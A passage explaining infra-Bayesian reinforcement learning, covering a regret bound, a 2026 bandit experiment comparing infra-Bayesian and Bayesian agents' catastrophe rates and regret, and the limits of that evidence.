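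They measure regret against the best average reward that a true hypothesis guarantees. For a task with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, they prove total regret over T episodes is at most about H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors, so average regret per episode tends to zero as T grows. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve √T regret. They also assume the agent knows its reward function.

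Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In their main test, an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines that pay 1 with probability 0.7 and 0.3. In a risky world, the better machine also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agent assigns the risky world a prior probability, while the infra-Bayesian agent does not assign it a probability and picks the machine with the better worst case across the safe and risky worlds.

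| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In the dangerous setting, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In the mostly safe setting, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's, because it avoided the better machine almost the whole time.

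Both agents had the trap among their hypotheses, so this is evidence about a wrong prior and doesn't test a danger that the designers left out of those hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues' agent also handles only small problems in which the state doesn't change, and its regret bound grows in proportion to time.

Sets of distributions make it more likely, but not certain, that at least one hypothesis is true, because a loose statement is true in more worlds than an exact one. If every hypothesis limits flooding to 3% and the tunnel floods on half the days in winter, Appel and Kosoy's guarantee doesn't apply.
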